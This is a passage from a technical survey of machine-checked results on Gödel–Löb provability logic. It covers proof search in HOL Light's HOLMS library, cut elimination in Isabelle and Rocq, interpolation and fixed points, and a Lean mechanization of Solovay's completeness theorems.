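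Such a proof needs many small derivations inside GL that a textbook can leave out. Maggesi and Perini Brogi had to prove about 120 of them, some without help from HOL Light's automation. Their theorem at first covered only models whose points are lists of formulas, a restriction that would get little attention in a paper proof. To extend it to models built from any infinite type of objects, they proved that the same formulas are true at suitably matched points in two models.

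### From completeness to a usable procedure

The proof also limits how large a countermodel has to be. If we ignore the order of the lists, each point amounts to a choice between B and ¬B for every subformula B, so a countermodel to a formula with n subformulas needs at most 2ⁿ points. For n = 10 that is 1,024 points, with 2 to the power 1,048,576 ways to draw arrows among them, although most are not transitive. A procedure based on this bound could need exponential memory, while the best known methods for GL need only polynomial memory.

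In their first, simpler attempt, Maggesi and Perini Brogi used the completeness theorem to turn "GL proves A" into a statement about models, then gave that statement to HOL Light's general first-order prover. This worked for □(p ↔ q) → (□p ↔ □q), which had taken ten lines to prove by hand, but failed on □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, one of the simplest instances of Löb's axiom.

They then turned to Sara Negri's labelled sequent calculus for GL. A sequent has formulas on its left and right, and it holds if at least one formula on the right is true whenever all the formulas on the left are true. In a labelled calculus, each formula is labelled with the name of a point, and x : A means that A is true at x. Sequents can also contain statements such as xRy, which means that an arrow leads from x to y.

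Searching for a proof from the bottom up amounts to trying to build a countermodel. Formulas on the left are to be true and those on the right false, and each rule adds something that must then also hold:

| What the search has | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A → B false at x | A true at x and B false at x |
| A → B true at x | Two branches, with A false at x in one and B true at x in the other |
| □A true at x, arrow from x to y | A true at y |
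| □A false at x | A new point y, an arrow from x to y, A false at y, **□A true at y** |
| Arrows from x to y and from y to z | An arrow from x to z |

A branch closes when it makes a formula both true and false at the same point, makes ⊥ true, or has an arrow from a point to itself. If every branch closes, there is no countermodel and the search has produced a proof. If no rule can add anything to an open branch, that branch describes a countermodel.

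The entry in bold makes this a calculus for GL. In an ordinary modal logic, if □A is false at x, we know only that A is false at some y that x leads to. In a finite GL-model, we can choose y to be a last such point, as in the earlier argument that Löb's axiom holds in these models, so □A is true at y.

### Two searches by hand

Start with Löb's axiom, □(□p → p) → □p.

1. Suppose it is false at a point w. Then □(□p → p) is true at w and □p is false there.
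2. Because □p is false at w, add a point x and an arrow from w to x. At x, p is false and □p is true.
3. Because □(□p → p) is true at w, the formula □p → p is true at x.
4. This splits the search. In one branch □p is false at x, but step 2 made it true. In the other p is true at x, but step 2 made it false.

Both branches close, so GL proves the axiom.

Without the bold entry, step 2 would make p false at x but leave □p without a truth value there. The branch with □p false at x would then stay open and require another point y where p is false. By transitivity, w has an arrow to y, so □p → p is also true at y. The same situation would then repeat, and the search would keep adding points forever.

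Now take □p → p.

1. Suppose it is false at w. Then □p is true at w and p is false there.
2. The truth of □p at w has consequences only for points that w has an arrow to, and there are none. No other rule applies.

The search stops with an open branch. The countermodel is a single point with no arrows, where p is false.

### The tactic and its tests

In HOL Light, each rule of the calculus is a tactic. Statements that must be true become hypotheses, and those that must be false become a disjunction to be proved. A successful search ends in a kernel-checked theorem that GL proves the formula, so a bug in the search could at worst make it fail or run forever.

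As a first test, Maggesi and Perini Brogi ran the procedure on 56 of the axioms and lemmas they had already derived in GL, and it proved them all in about 3.5 seconds. It also took a few seconds to prove several formulas with a meaning in arithmetic. These included the formalized second incompleteness theorem, ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, and the statement that if PA does not prove its own inconsistency, it can neither prove nor refute Gödel's sentence.

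The example of a formula that GL does not prove is □(□p ∨ □¬p) → (□p ∨ □¬p). In arithmetic, it means that if PA proves that p is either provable or refutable, then p is either provable or refutable. The countermodel has a starting point with arrows to two other points, and p is true at one of these and false at the other. No arrows leave these two points, so □p and □¬p are both true at each. Neither is true at the starting point, so the formula fails there.

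Negative answers were less secure in 2023. The program displayed the information needed to build a countermodel, but HOL Light did not check that the model worked. The guarantee that the search would end also relied on a theorem that Negri published in 2014 and that was proved outside HOL Light. The search is a program that calls HOL Light's tactics, so no object in the logic represents it, and one cannot directly prove there that the search always ends.

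### HOLMS and certified countermodels

The GL code grew into the HOLMS library. Bilotta, Maggesi and colleagues began generalizing it in *Growing HOLMS, a HOL Light Library for Modal Systems* (2024), starting with K, the basic logic that has only axiom K and necessitation. By 2026 the library covered seven logics: K, T, B, K4, S4, S5 and GL. They share much of the completeness proof, but each has its own definition of the arrows and its own proof that they behave as required.

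HOLMS now also checks countermodels, as described in *A Modular Framework for Proof-Search via Formalised Modal Completeness in HOL Light* (Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2026). After a failed search, one command extracts a candidate model, and another proves as a HOL Light theorem that the model is of the right kind and that the formula is false in it. The check can be slow because transitivity is a condition on every triple of points. The paper also reports that proof search for GL is substantially faster than in the 2023 version.

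For example, HOLMS proves □◇a → □b in GL, even though a and b are unrelated. Under the arithmetical reading, □◇a means that PA proves that a is consistent with PA. By the second incompleteness theorem, this happens only if PA is inconsistent, in which case PA proves every sentence, including b. HOLMS also produces a certified countermodel showing that T, the logic with □A → A as an axiom, does not prove Löb's axiom.

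Only four of the seven logics, K, T, B and GL, have full decision procedures in HOLMS. K4 has axiom 4 in place of Löb's axiom, and its search can fall into the endless loop described above. HOLMS stops such a search by limiting the size of the model, but it does not certify the resulting countermodel. *A Modular Proof of Semantic Completeness for Normal Systems* (Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2025) reports this limitation only for K4, while the 2026 work on Grzegorczyk logic also reports it for S4 and S5.

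### Grzegorczyk logic by translation

Grzegorczyk logic, or Grz, has the axiom □(□(A → □A) → A) → A. It is the logic of finite partial orders, where every point has an arrow to itself and there are no other cycles. Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2026), in *Growing HOLMS*, decide it without writing a new prover. They translate each formula A into a formula A⁺ by replacing every □B, from the inside out, with □B ∧ B, or "B is provable and true". They then mechanize a theorem due to Kuznetsov, Goldblatt and Boolos:

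Grz proves A if and only if GL proves A⁺.

The proof gives every point of a finite GL-model an arrow to itself, which turns the model into a finite partial order. A is true at a point of the new model exactly when A⁺ is true at the same point of the original. For example, □p → p translates to the tautology (□p ∧ p) → p, so Grz proves □p → p even though GL does not.

One of Bilotta and colleagues' test formulas concerns a statement a that could still turn out either true or false. It states that some reachable point is "penultimate" for a or for ¬a. A point is penultimate for a if a is true there, can become false later, and stays false once it does. After translation and conversion to a normal form, the formula has size 4,359, and they report that the prover succeeded in 1.58 seconds on a mid-level personal computer. For ◇□a → □◇a, whose translation has size only 59, the search failed and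 returned a three-point GL-model. Adding an arrow from each point to itself turned this model into a certified countermodel for Grz.

The translation duplicates the contents of every box, so each level of nesting roughly doubles the formula's length, and ten nested boxes make it about a thousand times longer. The two logics are equally hard in theory, so the growth comes from the method. Bilotta and colleagues plan to look for ways to avoid it.

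### What the Lean version adds

The Lean library of Saitou and Noguchi contains modal completeness as part of a larger theorem, which shows that ten descriptions of GL are equivalent. These include the usual axioms, two kinds of sequent calculus, truth in all finite GL-models, and truth in all finite GL-models whose points are the numbers 0 to n − 1. One of the sequent calculi is labelled, like the one in HOL Light. In the Lean library, though, "the calculus proves A" is itself a statement in Lean, so one can prove general facts about the calculus. The equivalence theorem does not find a derivation or a countermodel for a particular formula.

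The HOL Light tactic is the best choice for finding out whether GL proves a particular formula. Once it returns a certified answer, that answer holds whether or not the search would terminate on every other formula. For example, the outcome of a game between modal agents depends on whether GL proves each of finitely many formulas.

Proving that a program that calls a GL prover always finishes with the right answer requires a theorem about the prover's behaviour on every input. A termination proof on paper cannot supply that theorem inside a proof assistant. For conclusions about arithmetic, the Lean library has the advantage of containing both GL and the provability predicate of PA, while HOLMS covers only modal logic.

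## What has been machine-checked about cut elimination, interpolation and fixed points in GL?

The proof assistants Isabelle and Rocq have each verified a proof that cuts can be removed from GL derivations. Rocq has also verified uniform interpolation, and Lean has verified Craig interpolation and the fixed-point theorem. The work exposed one incomplete published proof and one ambiguous one, but no false theorem.

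### The box rule and the cut rule

The prover in HOL Light attaches every formula to a named point of a model. An older sequent calculus for GL, due to Sambin and Valentini, does without the names. The sequent Γ ⇒ Δ has the formulas Γ on its left and Δ on its right. Besides the usual rules for →, the calculus has one rule for the box:

from □A, Γ, □Γ ⇒ A, infer □Γ ⇒ □A.

Here □Γ contains □B for every B in Γ. Löb's axiom justifies the rule's apparently circular use of □A as an assumption in the proof of A. By the premise, Γ and □Γ together imply □A → A. By necessitation, K and axiom 4, □Γ then implies □(□A → A), which implies □A by Löb's axiom.

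To derive Löb's axiom, let A be p and let Γ contain only □p → p. The premise is then □p, □p → p, □(□p → p) ⇒ p, which holds by propositional logic, and the rule gives □(□p → p) ⇒ □p.

The cut rule is the formal counterpart of using a lemma:

from Γ₁ ⇒ A, Δ₁ and A, Γ₂ ⇒ Δ₂, infer Γ₁, Γ₂ ⇒ Δ₁, Δ₂.

The cut rule lets the calculus imitate modus ponens. But the lemma A does not appear in the rule's conclusion, so someone working backwards would have to guess it. Every other rule has only subformulas of its conclusion in its premises. A proof without cuts therefore contains only subformulas of what it proves, which keeps the search for a proof finite and lets a program extract information from the proof. Cut elimination is the theorem that anything provable with cuts is also provable without them.

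### The dispute over Valentini's proof

The standard way to remove cuts is to replace each one with cuts on smaller formulas or cuts higher up in the proof. In GL, one case resists this. Suppose a proof derives □X ⇒ □B by the box rule, derives □B, □X ⇒ □C by the same rule, and then cuts □B to reach □X ⇒ □C. The premises of the two box rules were

- □B, X, □X ⇒ B
- □C, B, □B, X, □X ⇒ C

To derive □X ⇒ □C directly, we need □C, X, □X ⇒ C, so we have to remove B and □B from the lower premise. A cut with the upper premise removes B, which is progress because B is smaller than □B. Removing □B requires another cut on □B, the original cut formula, and the derivation on one side of that cut may be taller than before.

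In 1983 Valentini dealt with this by adding a third measure, width, and arguing by induction on size, height and width. Valentini's sequents were sets of formulas, in which a repeated formula counts once. Many proof theorists prefer multisets, which count repetitions, because merging two copies of a formula is then an explicit step, called contraction. Critics claimed that Valentini's proof had a gap, and in a 2001 workshop paper Moen claimed that the proposed algorithms for eliminating cuts in GL do not terminate. Several authors responded with new proofs.

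Goré and Ramanayake (2012), in *Valentini's cut-elimination for provability logic resolved*, decided the question in Valentini's favour and showed that the criticism of his proof was mistaken. They worked with multisets and made the hidden contractions explicit. Dawson and Goré had published an Isabelle verification in 2010, after an earlier conference version of the pen-and-paper proof. Accounts differ on which of these settled the matter. Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026), in *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, credit the mechanization, while Goré, Ramanayake and Shillito (2021), in *Cut-Elimination for Provability Logic by Terminating Proof-Search*, credit the pen-and-paper proof and treat the Isabelle work as later confirmation.

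### A simpler proof, rebuilt in Rocq

In 2016 Brighton published a much simpler argument that uses only two measures, the size of the cut formula and a height taken from backward proof search. Goré and colleagues set out to mechanize it in Rocq but could not tell how to read its rules. The argument needs every sequent to have a derivation of maximum height, where a derivation may still have unproved sequents at the top. Brighton's sequents use sets of formulas, and adding a formula to a set that already contains it changes nothing. The backward step from ⇒ p → q to p ⇒ q may therefore also keep a copy of p → q on the right. The same step can then be repeated forever, so there is no maximum height. Brighton may have meant the rule to discard the copy, but then the calculus needs a new completeness proof and one case of the argument fails as written, though Goré and colleagues thought that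 case could be repaired.

They used multisets instead, and restricted the search to apply the box rule only to sequents that do not already hold trivially, for instance by having the same boxed formula on both sides. They then gave each sequent a pair of numbers: the number of boxed subformulas that are not yet on the left as whole formulas, and the number of arrows. Applied backwards, the box rule puts a new boxed formula on the left, so the box count falls. The rules for → remove an arrow and never raise the box count. Pairs are compared by box count first, so every step lowers the pair and every search must end. In the derivation of Löb's axiom above, for example, the pair falls from (1, 1) for the conclusion to (0, 2) for the premise.

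Each sequent therefore has a maximum search height, which replaces Valentini's width. In the difficult case, the cut on □B has the conclusion □C, X, □X ⇒ C. This sequent is one backward step from □X ⇒ □C, so its maximum height is smaller and the induction hypothesis applies. *Direct Elimination of Additive-Cuts in GL4ip* (Goré and Shillito, 2022) reuses the technique in Rocq for an intuitionistic version of GL.

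### Removing cuts and knowing that they can go

The Rocq theorem turns cut-free derivations of a cut's two premises into a cut-free derivation of its conclusion. Applying it repeatedly from the top of a proof downwards removes every cut.

Saitou and Noguchi's Lean library proves a weaker result, that any sequent provable with cuts is also provable without them. The argument uses models. Any provable sequent is true at every point of every finite GL-model, and any sequent true at all those points has a cut-free proof. This shows that a cut-free proof exists without transforming the original proof into one. Saitou and Noguchi say that this is all they need, because they introduced the cut rule only to match modus ponens, and they leave mechanizing an algorithm to do this transformation for later.

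Goré and colleagues address the objection that a cut-elimination procedure is unnecessary because models already show that cuts are dispensable. They reply that their proof never uses completeness, and that they took care to make each step change the given derivations locally. The procedure matters in practice for interpolation, where the output depends on having an actual cut-free proof.

### Interpolation

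The Craig interpolation theorem for GL states that if GL proves A → B, there is a formula C such that GL proves A → C and C → B, and every variable in C occurs in both A and B. For example, let A be □(□p → p) ∧ □(p → q) and B be □(q ∨ r). A implies □p by Löb's axiom, and therefore implies □q. The only shared variable is q, and □q is an interpolant.

Saitou and Noguchi mechanized the interpolation theorem by Maehara's method, which builds the interpolant from a cut-free proof. The method divides the formulas of each sequent into an A-side and a B-side, finds interpolants for the sequents at the top of the proof, and works down. At the box rule, an interpolant C for the premise becomes □C for the conclusion if the new boxed formula belongs to the B-side, and ¬□¬C if it belongs to the A-side. The proof must be cut-free because a cut formula might contain variables that belong to neither side.

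Lean can compute these interpolants, but only from a cut-free derivation that the user enters by hand, because the library has no automatic search that produces one. A proof through models doesn't provide such a derivation, and the library can't convert a proof with cuts into one because its cut elimination doesn't return a derivation. HOL Light's labelled prover doesn't solve this problem either. Saitou and Noguchi report that it seems to be open whether interpolation can be proved from the labelled calculus for GL.

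The same library contains a proof that interpolation fails for the logic D, which adds the axioms ¬□⊥ and □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B) to GL but drops the necessitation rule.

### The gap in a proof of uniform interpolation

A uniform interpolant depends on A and the variable p to be removed, but not on B. It is a formula C without p such that GL proves A → C and also proves C → B for every B without p that follows from A. In the example above, □q is uniform. If □q is true at a point, we can make p true at every point accessible from it. This makes A true at the original point without changing the truth of any formula that lacks p, so every consequence of A without p was already true there.

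*Interpolation in Proof Theory* (van der Giessen, Jalali and Kuznets, 2026) explains that Craig interpolation starts from a proof of A → B, while uniform interpolation has no B to start from and uses the proof search for a single formula. Bílková published a uniform interpolation construction of this kind for GL in 2016.

In *Mechanised uniform interpolation for modal logics K, GL, and iSL*, Férée, van der Giessen, van Gool and colleagues (2024) wrote the computation of uniform interpolants as a program in Rocq and proved it correct for K, GL and iSL, an intuitionistic logic with a stronger Löb axiom. While working on GL, they found that Bílková's proof was incomplete. They corrected the construction itself, and the Rocq proof covers the corrected version.

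The published sequent-based method for finding the interpolants needed correcting, but the theorem itself was never in doubt. According to *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (Visser and Litak, 2024), Shavrukov had proved uniform interpolation for GL by another method in 1993, and two further proofs followed in the mid-1990s.

### Fixed points

The diagonal lemma supplies sentences that refer to their own provability. The fixed-point theorem of GL shows that such sentences always have an equivalent without the self-reference. Let A(p) be a formula in which every occurrence of p is inside a box. Then:

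- **Existence.** There is a formula D, without p and with no variables beyond those of A, such that GL proves D ↔ A(D).
- **Uniqueness.** If GL also proves E ↔ A(E), then GL proves D ↔ E.

The condition on p is necessary. Every formula solves p ↔ p, and none solves p ↔ ¬p.

Finite GL-models show why the equation p ↔ A(p) has at most one solution. Since p occurs only inside boxes, the only values of p that affect A(p) at a point are those at the points it leads to. At a point with no outgoing arrows, every boxed formula is true, so the equation determines the value of p. We can then work backwards along the arrows to determine p everywhere else.

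That one formula D expresses the solution in all models is less obvious, and Saitou and Noguchi obtain it from interpolation. Write E(p) for "p ↔ A(p) holds, and provably holds". By the argument just given, E(p) and E(q) together imply p → q, so GL proves

(E(p) ∧ p) → (E(q) → q).

The left side does not contain q and the right side does not contain p, so an interpolant D contains neither. It follows from E(p) ∧ p and implies E(q) → q. Renaming q to p shows that GL proves E(p) → (p ↔ D). In any finite GL-model we can choose p so that the equation holds everywhere. D then agrees with p throughout the model, so D ↔ A(D) is true there.

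The same method solves particular equations.

The solution of **p ↔ ¬□p** is ¬□⊥. At a point with no outgoing arrows, □p is true, so p is false. Every other point has an arrow to a point of this kind, so □p is false at that other point and p is true. Thus p is true exactly at the points with an outgoing arrow, which are the points where ¬□⊥ is true. In PA, every sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

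For p ↔ □p, p is true at any point with no outgoing arrows, because □p is true there. If p is true at every point that x leads to, then □p is true at x, and so is p. The solution is therefore ⊤, the always-true formula, which is the modal form of the answer to Henkin's question.

The solution of **p ↔ (□p → q)** is □q → q. Suppose p agrees with □q → q at every point that x leads to. At x, □p then has the same value as □(□q → q), which by Löb's axiom has the same value as □q. So p agrees with □q → q at x as well. With σ for q, p is the sentence ψ from the proof of Löb's theorem, so PA proves ψ ↔ (□σ → σ). The theorem's hypothesis, that PA proves □σ → σ, is therefore equivalent to PA proving ψ.

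Modal agents that search for proofs about each other have definitions of the same kind, with several equations at once.

### Gignoux's proofs with loops

A second Lean mechanization of interpolation uses a different notion of proof. Shamkanov (2014), in *Circular Proofs for Gödel-Löb Logic*, allowed proofs in GL to contain cycles. The box rule then no longer needs the extra assumption □A:

from Γ, □Γ ⇒ A, infer □Γ ⇒ □A.

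Proving □(□p → p) ⇒ □p with this rule requires proving □p → p, □(□p → p) ⇒ p. The rule for → splits this into two branches. One has p on both sides, so it is finished. The other is □(□p → p) ⇒ □p, p, which follows from the original sequent, so the proof loops back to the start.

The loop is sound because it passes through the box rule. If the starting sequent were false at some point in a finite GL-model, it would also be false at a point further along an arrow. Repeating this would give an endless path, which finite GL-models don't have.

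Shamkanov used these proofs to show Lyndon interpolation, in which a variable may appear positively in the interpolant only if it appears positively in both A and B, and likewise for negatively. An occurrence is negative if it is to the left of an odd number of arrows. The ordinary box rule makes such an interpolant hard to read off from a proof, because the boxed formula it introduces is on the right in the conclusion and on the left in the premise.

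Gignoux's master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Proofs as Coalgebras* (2026), does not require a proof to be a tree or have a starting point. It defines a proof as a set of nodes with a map, called a coalgebra, that assigns to each node a rule and the nodes for its premises. Conditions on infinite paths rule out unsound loops. The thesis proves Lyndon interpolation for GL, and its Lean part, *Craig Interpolation for GL via Coalgebraic Proofs in Lean 4*, contains a sorry-free proof of Craig interpolation.

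A loop in a proof makes an interpolant depend on itself, and a fixed point removes the dependence. Gignoux therefore needed part of the fixed-point theorem before proving interpolation, and used models to mechanize it for formulas of the form □A and ¬□¬A. Saitou and Noguchi derived fixed points from interpolation and obtained the general fixed-point theorem. Their interpolants are computable in Lean, unlike Gignoux's.

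### How far to trust the paper proofs

The theorems in this area have been more reliable than the syntactic arguments for them. Cut elimination and uniform interpolation both had independent proofs, so a flaw in one proof did not undermine the result. But another proof of the theorem does not correct a flawed procedure, so someone who wants to run a published procedure is better off with a mechanized version where one exists. These cases can't be used to estimate how often such arguments are wrong, because the dispute over Valentini's proof is part of why people mechanized cut elimination.

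Formalizing these proofs is difficult partly because they have so many cases. Saitou and Noguchi remark that logicians doing an induction over formulas or rules usually write out a few representative cases and omit the rest. In a proof assistant, every case has to be proved. Saitou and Noguchi now leave many of these cases to the AI model Claude, after deciding on the statements and the strategy themselves.

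Logicians have long sought the provability logic of Heyting arithmetic, which has the axioms of PA but not the law of excluded middle. Mojtahedi announced a solution in 2022, but its only proof is long, which makes the result less secure. Saitou and Noguchi reported in 2026 that the preprint was still under review, and they plan to mechanize the proof.

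## Does GL capture everything arithmetic can prove about its own provability?

Yes, GL captures every general law that PA can prove about its own provability and that can be written with variables, connectives and the box. Solovay proved this in 1976, and the Lean library of Saitou and Noguchi contains a mechanized proof. The library also contains Solovay's second theorem, about which laws are true, whether or not PA can prove them, and a classification of the logics that arise from other pairs of theories.

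### What the theorem states

A realization f assigns a sentence of arithmetic f(p) to each modal variable p. It extends to all modal formulas: f(⊥) is ⊥, f(A → B) is f(A) → f(B), and f(□A) is □f(A), where the second box is PA's provability predicate. If f(p) is 0 = 1, for example, then f(□p → p) is the sentence "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1".

- **Soundness.** If GL proves A, then PA proves f(A) for every realization f.
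- **Completeness.** If GL does not prove A, then PA does not prove f(A) for some realization f.

Soundness is the easy half, because D1, D2 and the formalized Löb's theorem match the rules and axioms of GL.

In the completeness half, the realization depends on A, and PA may still prove A's translation under other realizations. For example, GL does not prove p, but PA proves f(p) if f(p) is 0 = 0. When A has no variables, every realization gives the same translation, so GL proves A exactly when PA proves that translation.

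The theorem holds for IΣ1 as well as PA, so both theories have the same provability logic, GL, even though PA is stronger. GL captures the laws of provability but not all of its structure. Suppose we count two sentences as the same when a theory proves them equivalent. With only "and", "or" and "not" as operations, the resulting algebras for PA and the set theory ZF have the same structure, provided ZF is consistent. Saitou and Noguchi note that the algebras differ once the box is added as an operation.

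### Turning a countermodel into sentences

Suppose GL does not prove A. Modal completeness then gives a finite GL-model in which A is false at some point. We keep only that point and the points it leads to, and number them 1 to N, with A false at point 1. We then add a new point 0 with an arrow to every other point.

Solovay's idea was to find sentences λ₀, …, λ_N of arithmetic that imitate these points. To get them, he defined a function h that moves through the model:

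- h(0) = 0.
- Suppose h(n) = x. If n codes a proof that h does not end up at y, for some y that x leads to, then h(n + 1) = y. Otherwise h(n + 1) = x.

The sentence λ_x states that h reaches x and stays there forever. So h moves to a point only when it finds a proof that it will not stay there. The definition of h is circular, since h depends on proofs of sentences about h, but the diagonal lemma allows such definitions.

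The rest of the proof uses four facts.

**(a) PA proves that exactly one of λ₀, …, λ_N holds.** The function moves only along arrows, and a finite GL-model has no cycles, so the function must eventually stop.

**(b) If x leads to y, then PA proves λ_x → ¬□¬λ_y.** Suppose h ends up at x but PA proves ¬λ_y. Every provable sentence has infinitely many proofs, because we can pad a proof with idle steps. So some proof of ¬λ_y has a code larger than the time when h arrived at x, and h would have moved on to y. PA can carry out this argument.

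**(c) If x is not 0, then PA proves λ_x → □(λ_y for some y that x leads to).** Suppose h ends up at x. It moved there because of a proof of ¬λ_x, so □¬λ_x holds. The statement "h reaches x" is Σ1, so it is provable by the principle behind D3. After reaching x, h can only stay there or go to points that x leads to. PA therefore proves that h ends up at x or at one of those points, and since PA also proves ¬λ_x, it proves that h ends up at one of those points.

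**(d) λ₀ is true.** If h ended up at some other x, PA would prove ¬λ_x, as in (c). But PA proves only true sentences, so h would not end up at x, a contradiction. Hence h never leaves 0. PA cannot prove this, since the argument relies on PA's soundness.

Let f(p) be the disjunction of the sentences λ_x for all points x from 1 to N where p is true, or ⊥ if there are no such points. The truth lemma is that, for each x from 1 to N and every formula B, PA proves λ_x → f(B) if B is true at x, and λ_x → ¬f(B) if B is false at x.

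The proof is by induction on B. Variables follow from (a) and the definition of f, and the connectives are routine. There are two cases for the box:

- If □B is true at x, then B is true at every y that x leads to, so PA proves λ_y → f(B) for each of them. By D1 and D2, if it is provable that one of these λ_y holds, then f(B) is provable. By (c), λ_x implies the first of these, so it implies □f(B).
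- If □B is false at x, then B is false at some y that x leads to. PA proves λ_y → ¬f(B), and so f(B) → ¬λ_y. By D1 and D2 it proves □f(B) → □¬λ_y. By (b), λ_x rules out □¬λ_y, so it implies ¬□f(B).

A is false at point 1, so PA proves λ₁ → ¬f(A). If PA also proved f(A), it would prove ¬λ₁, and by D1 it would prove □¬λ₁. By (b), it would then prove ¬λ₀. But λ₀ is true, so PA does not prove f(A).

The extra point, 0, is necessary because (c) fails at the point where h actually stays. PA does not prove ¬λ₀, so the truth lemma cannot cover 0. The countermodel therefore has to consist of points that h could have moved to.

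### The proof applied to □p → p

The formula □p → p has a countermodel with a single point, 1, where p is false. Adding a point 0 gives a model with an arrow from 0 to 1.

Here h stays at 0 unless there is a proof that it will not stay at 1, in which case it moves to 1. It cannot leave 1, so λ₁ is equivalent to □¬λ₁. ¬λ₁ is therefore equivalent to its own unprovability, which makes it Gödel's sentence. By the fixed-point calculation for p ↔ ¬□p, ¬λ₁ is equivalent to PA's consistency. So λ₁ is equivalent to □⊥, and λ₀ to ¬□⊥.

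Since p is true nowhere, f(p) is ⊥, so f(□p → p) is □⊥ → ⊥. This sentence expresses the consistency of PA, which PA does not prove.

A larger countermodel gives a different realization. Let point 1 lead to point 2, with p true only at 2, and add point 0 as before. Facts (a) to (c) now determine all three sentences up to equivalence:

| Point | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 2 | □⊥ |
| 1 | □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥ |
| 0 | ¬□□⊥ |

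This time f(p) is □⊥, and f(□p → p) is □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves □⊥, and □⊥ is false.

The sentences in both examples are built from □⊥ alone, which works only when the model is a chain. Suppose point 1 leads to two points, 2 and 3, with no arrow between them. Then λ₂ and λ₃ each imply □⊥, and □⊥ implies that one of them holds. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both ¬λ₂ and ¬λ₃, and h would end up at 2 or 3 depending on the order of the proofs. PA cannot prove which it would be.

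Some device of this kind is necessary. Saitou and Noguchi have mechanized a theorem of Valentini and Solitro about realizations that use only sentences built from □⊥ using connectives and the box. Under this restriction, PA also proves every instance of □(□A → B) ∨ □(□B → A), which GL does not prove. The resulting logic, GL.3, is the logic of finite GL-models without branching.

### The Lean proof

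The Lean proof of Solovay's theorem was first free of `sorry` placeholders on 6 April 2025, and Saitou and Noguchi published their account in September 2026. They know of no earlier mechanization of the arithmetical side of provability logic.

They prove the theorem in a general form due to Albert Visser, which also covers theories that prove false sentences. Write □ⁿ⊥ for ⊥ with n boxes in front. The height of a theory T is the least n for which T proves □ⁿ⊥, where the box means provability in T. If there is no such n, the height is infinite. An inconsistent theory has height 0. PA has infinite height, because every sentence □ⁿ⊥ is false. Adding to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a theory that is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem, but proves its own inconsistency, so its height is 1.

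The theorem applies to any T that extends IΣ1 and has a Δ1-definable set of axioms. If T has infinite height, its provability logic is GL. If it has height n, the logic is GL with the extra axiom □ⁿ⊥. At height 1, for example, every formula □A is a law, because T proves that T proves everything. Solovay's theorem for PA is a corollary.

Changing the last step of the argument above gives this result. Let k be the number of arrows in the longest path starting from point 1, and suppose T proves f(A). Then T refutes λ₁ and λ₀ as before, so it proves that h ends up at one of the remaining points. The longest path from any of these has fewer than k arrows, and applying (c) repeatedly shows that T proves □ᵏ⊥. This is impossible if T has height greater than k. When T has finite height n, a formula that is not provable in GL with □ⁿ⊥ added as an axiom has a countermodel in which k is less than n.

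This step needs point 1 to lead to every other point, so that the longest path starts there. Saitou and Noguchi therefore needed modal completeness for rooted models, which have such a point. The usual version, as mechanized in HOL Light, is not stated for rooted models. They also needed completeness for trees, and one can turn a rooted model into a tree by replacing each point with the paths that lead to it from the root.

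In a tree, only one route leads to each point, so h is not needed. Becker and Sierra Miranda write out such a version, based on earlier work by Japaridze and by de Jongh, Jumelet and Montagna. For each point x they define a sentence ρ_x, which intuitively means "h passes through x". It states that h passes through the point just before x, that ¬λ_x is provable, and that the first proof of ¬λ_x comes before any proof of ¬λ_z for the other points z at the same fork. Then λ_x is equivalent to ρ_x together with the statement that ¬λ_y is unprovable for every y immediately after x.

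Each λ_x now refers to the codes of other λ sentences, while the ordinary diagonal lemma produces only one self-referential sentence. Saitou and Noguchi proved a simultaneous version. Given k formulas θ₁, …, θ_k, each with k free variables, it supplies sentences B₁, …, B_k such that the theory proves

B_i ↔ θ_i(⌜B₁⌝, …, ⌜B_k⌝) for every i.

The library also covers Grzegorczyk logic (Grz). If we read the box as "provable and true" instead of "provable", the laws that PA proves are exactly the theorems of Grz. This follows from Solovay's theorem and the translation from Grz into GL.

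### True but unprovable laws

PA is sound, so □σ → σ is true for every sentence σ, even though PA proves it only when it proves σ. Solovay's second theorem describes all the laws that are true for every choice of sentences, whether or not PA proves them. They are the theorems of the logic S, whose axioms are all theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A, and whose rules are modus ponens and substitution.

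S does not have the necessitation rule, because with it the axiom □A → A would make S inconsistent, just as adding that axiom to GL would. This fits the arithmetical reading, since a sentence can be true without being provable. S proves ¬□⊥, because PA is consistent, and ¬□¬□⊥, because PA does not prove its own consistency. S does not prove □¬□⊥.

Questions about S reduce to questions about GL. Let R be the conjunction of the formulas □B → B for all boxed subformulas □B of A. Then

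S proves A if and only if GL proves R → A.

A decision procedure for GL is therefore enough to decide S.

Saitou and Noguchi mechanized the second theorem too, and the proof depends on the reduction. Suppose S does not prove A. Then there is a rooted finite GL-model where R is true and A is false at the root. This time h starts at the root, with no extra point, and stays there. Property (c) fails at the root, but R can be used instead. If □B is a subformula of A that is true at the root, then B is true at all later points, and by R it is also true at the root. PA then proves λ_x → f(B) for every point x, so it proves f(B), and □f(B) follows. The truth lemma therefore holds at the root for every subformula of A. Since h in fact stays at the root, f(A) is false.

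### Which other logics are possible?

Solovay's two theorems read the box as provability in PA and characterize the modal formulas that PA proves under every realization and those that are true under every realization. The definition of a provability logic generalizes this by letting one theory, T, interpret the box and another, U, prove the realizations. The provability logic of T relative to U is the set of formulas A such that U proves f(A) for every realization f, with the box read as provability in T. This logic is GL when T and U are both PA, and S when T is PA and U is the set of all true sentences of arithmetic.

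Beklemishev completed the classification of these logics in a proof published in 1990, after contributions by Artemov, Visser, Japaridze and others. With help from Claude, Saitou and Noguchi have mechanized the classification for every T covered by their version of Solovay's theorem and any arithmetical theory U.

The classification uses the height of a rooted model, which is the length of the longest path from its root. The trace of a logic L is the set of heights at which some theorem of L fails at the root of some finite GL-model. GL has an empty trace. Let Fₙ be the formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, which fails at the root exactly when the model has height n.

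If infinitely many numbers are missing from the trace of L, then L is GL together with Fₙ for every n in the trace. If only finitely many are missing, let L⁻ be GL with the axiom that the height is one of the missing numbers. There are then two cases:

- If L has a theorem that S does not prove, L is L⁻.
- Otherwise L is either GL with Fₙ for every n in the trace, or the set of formulas that L⁻ shares with S, or the set that it shares with D.

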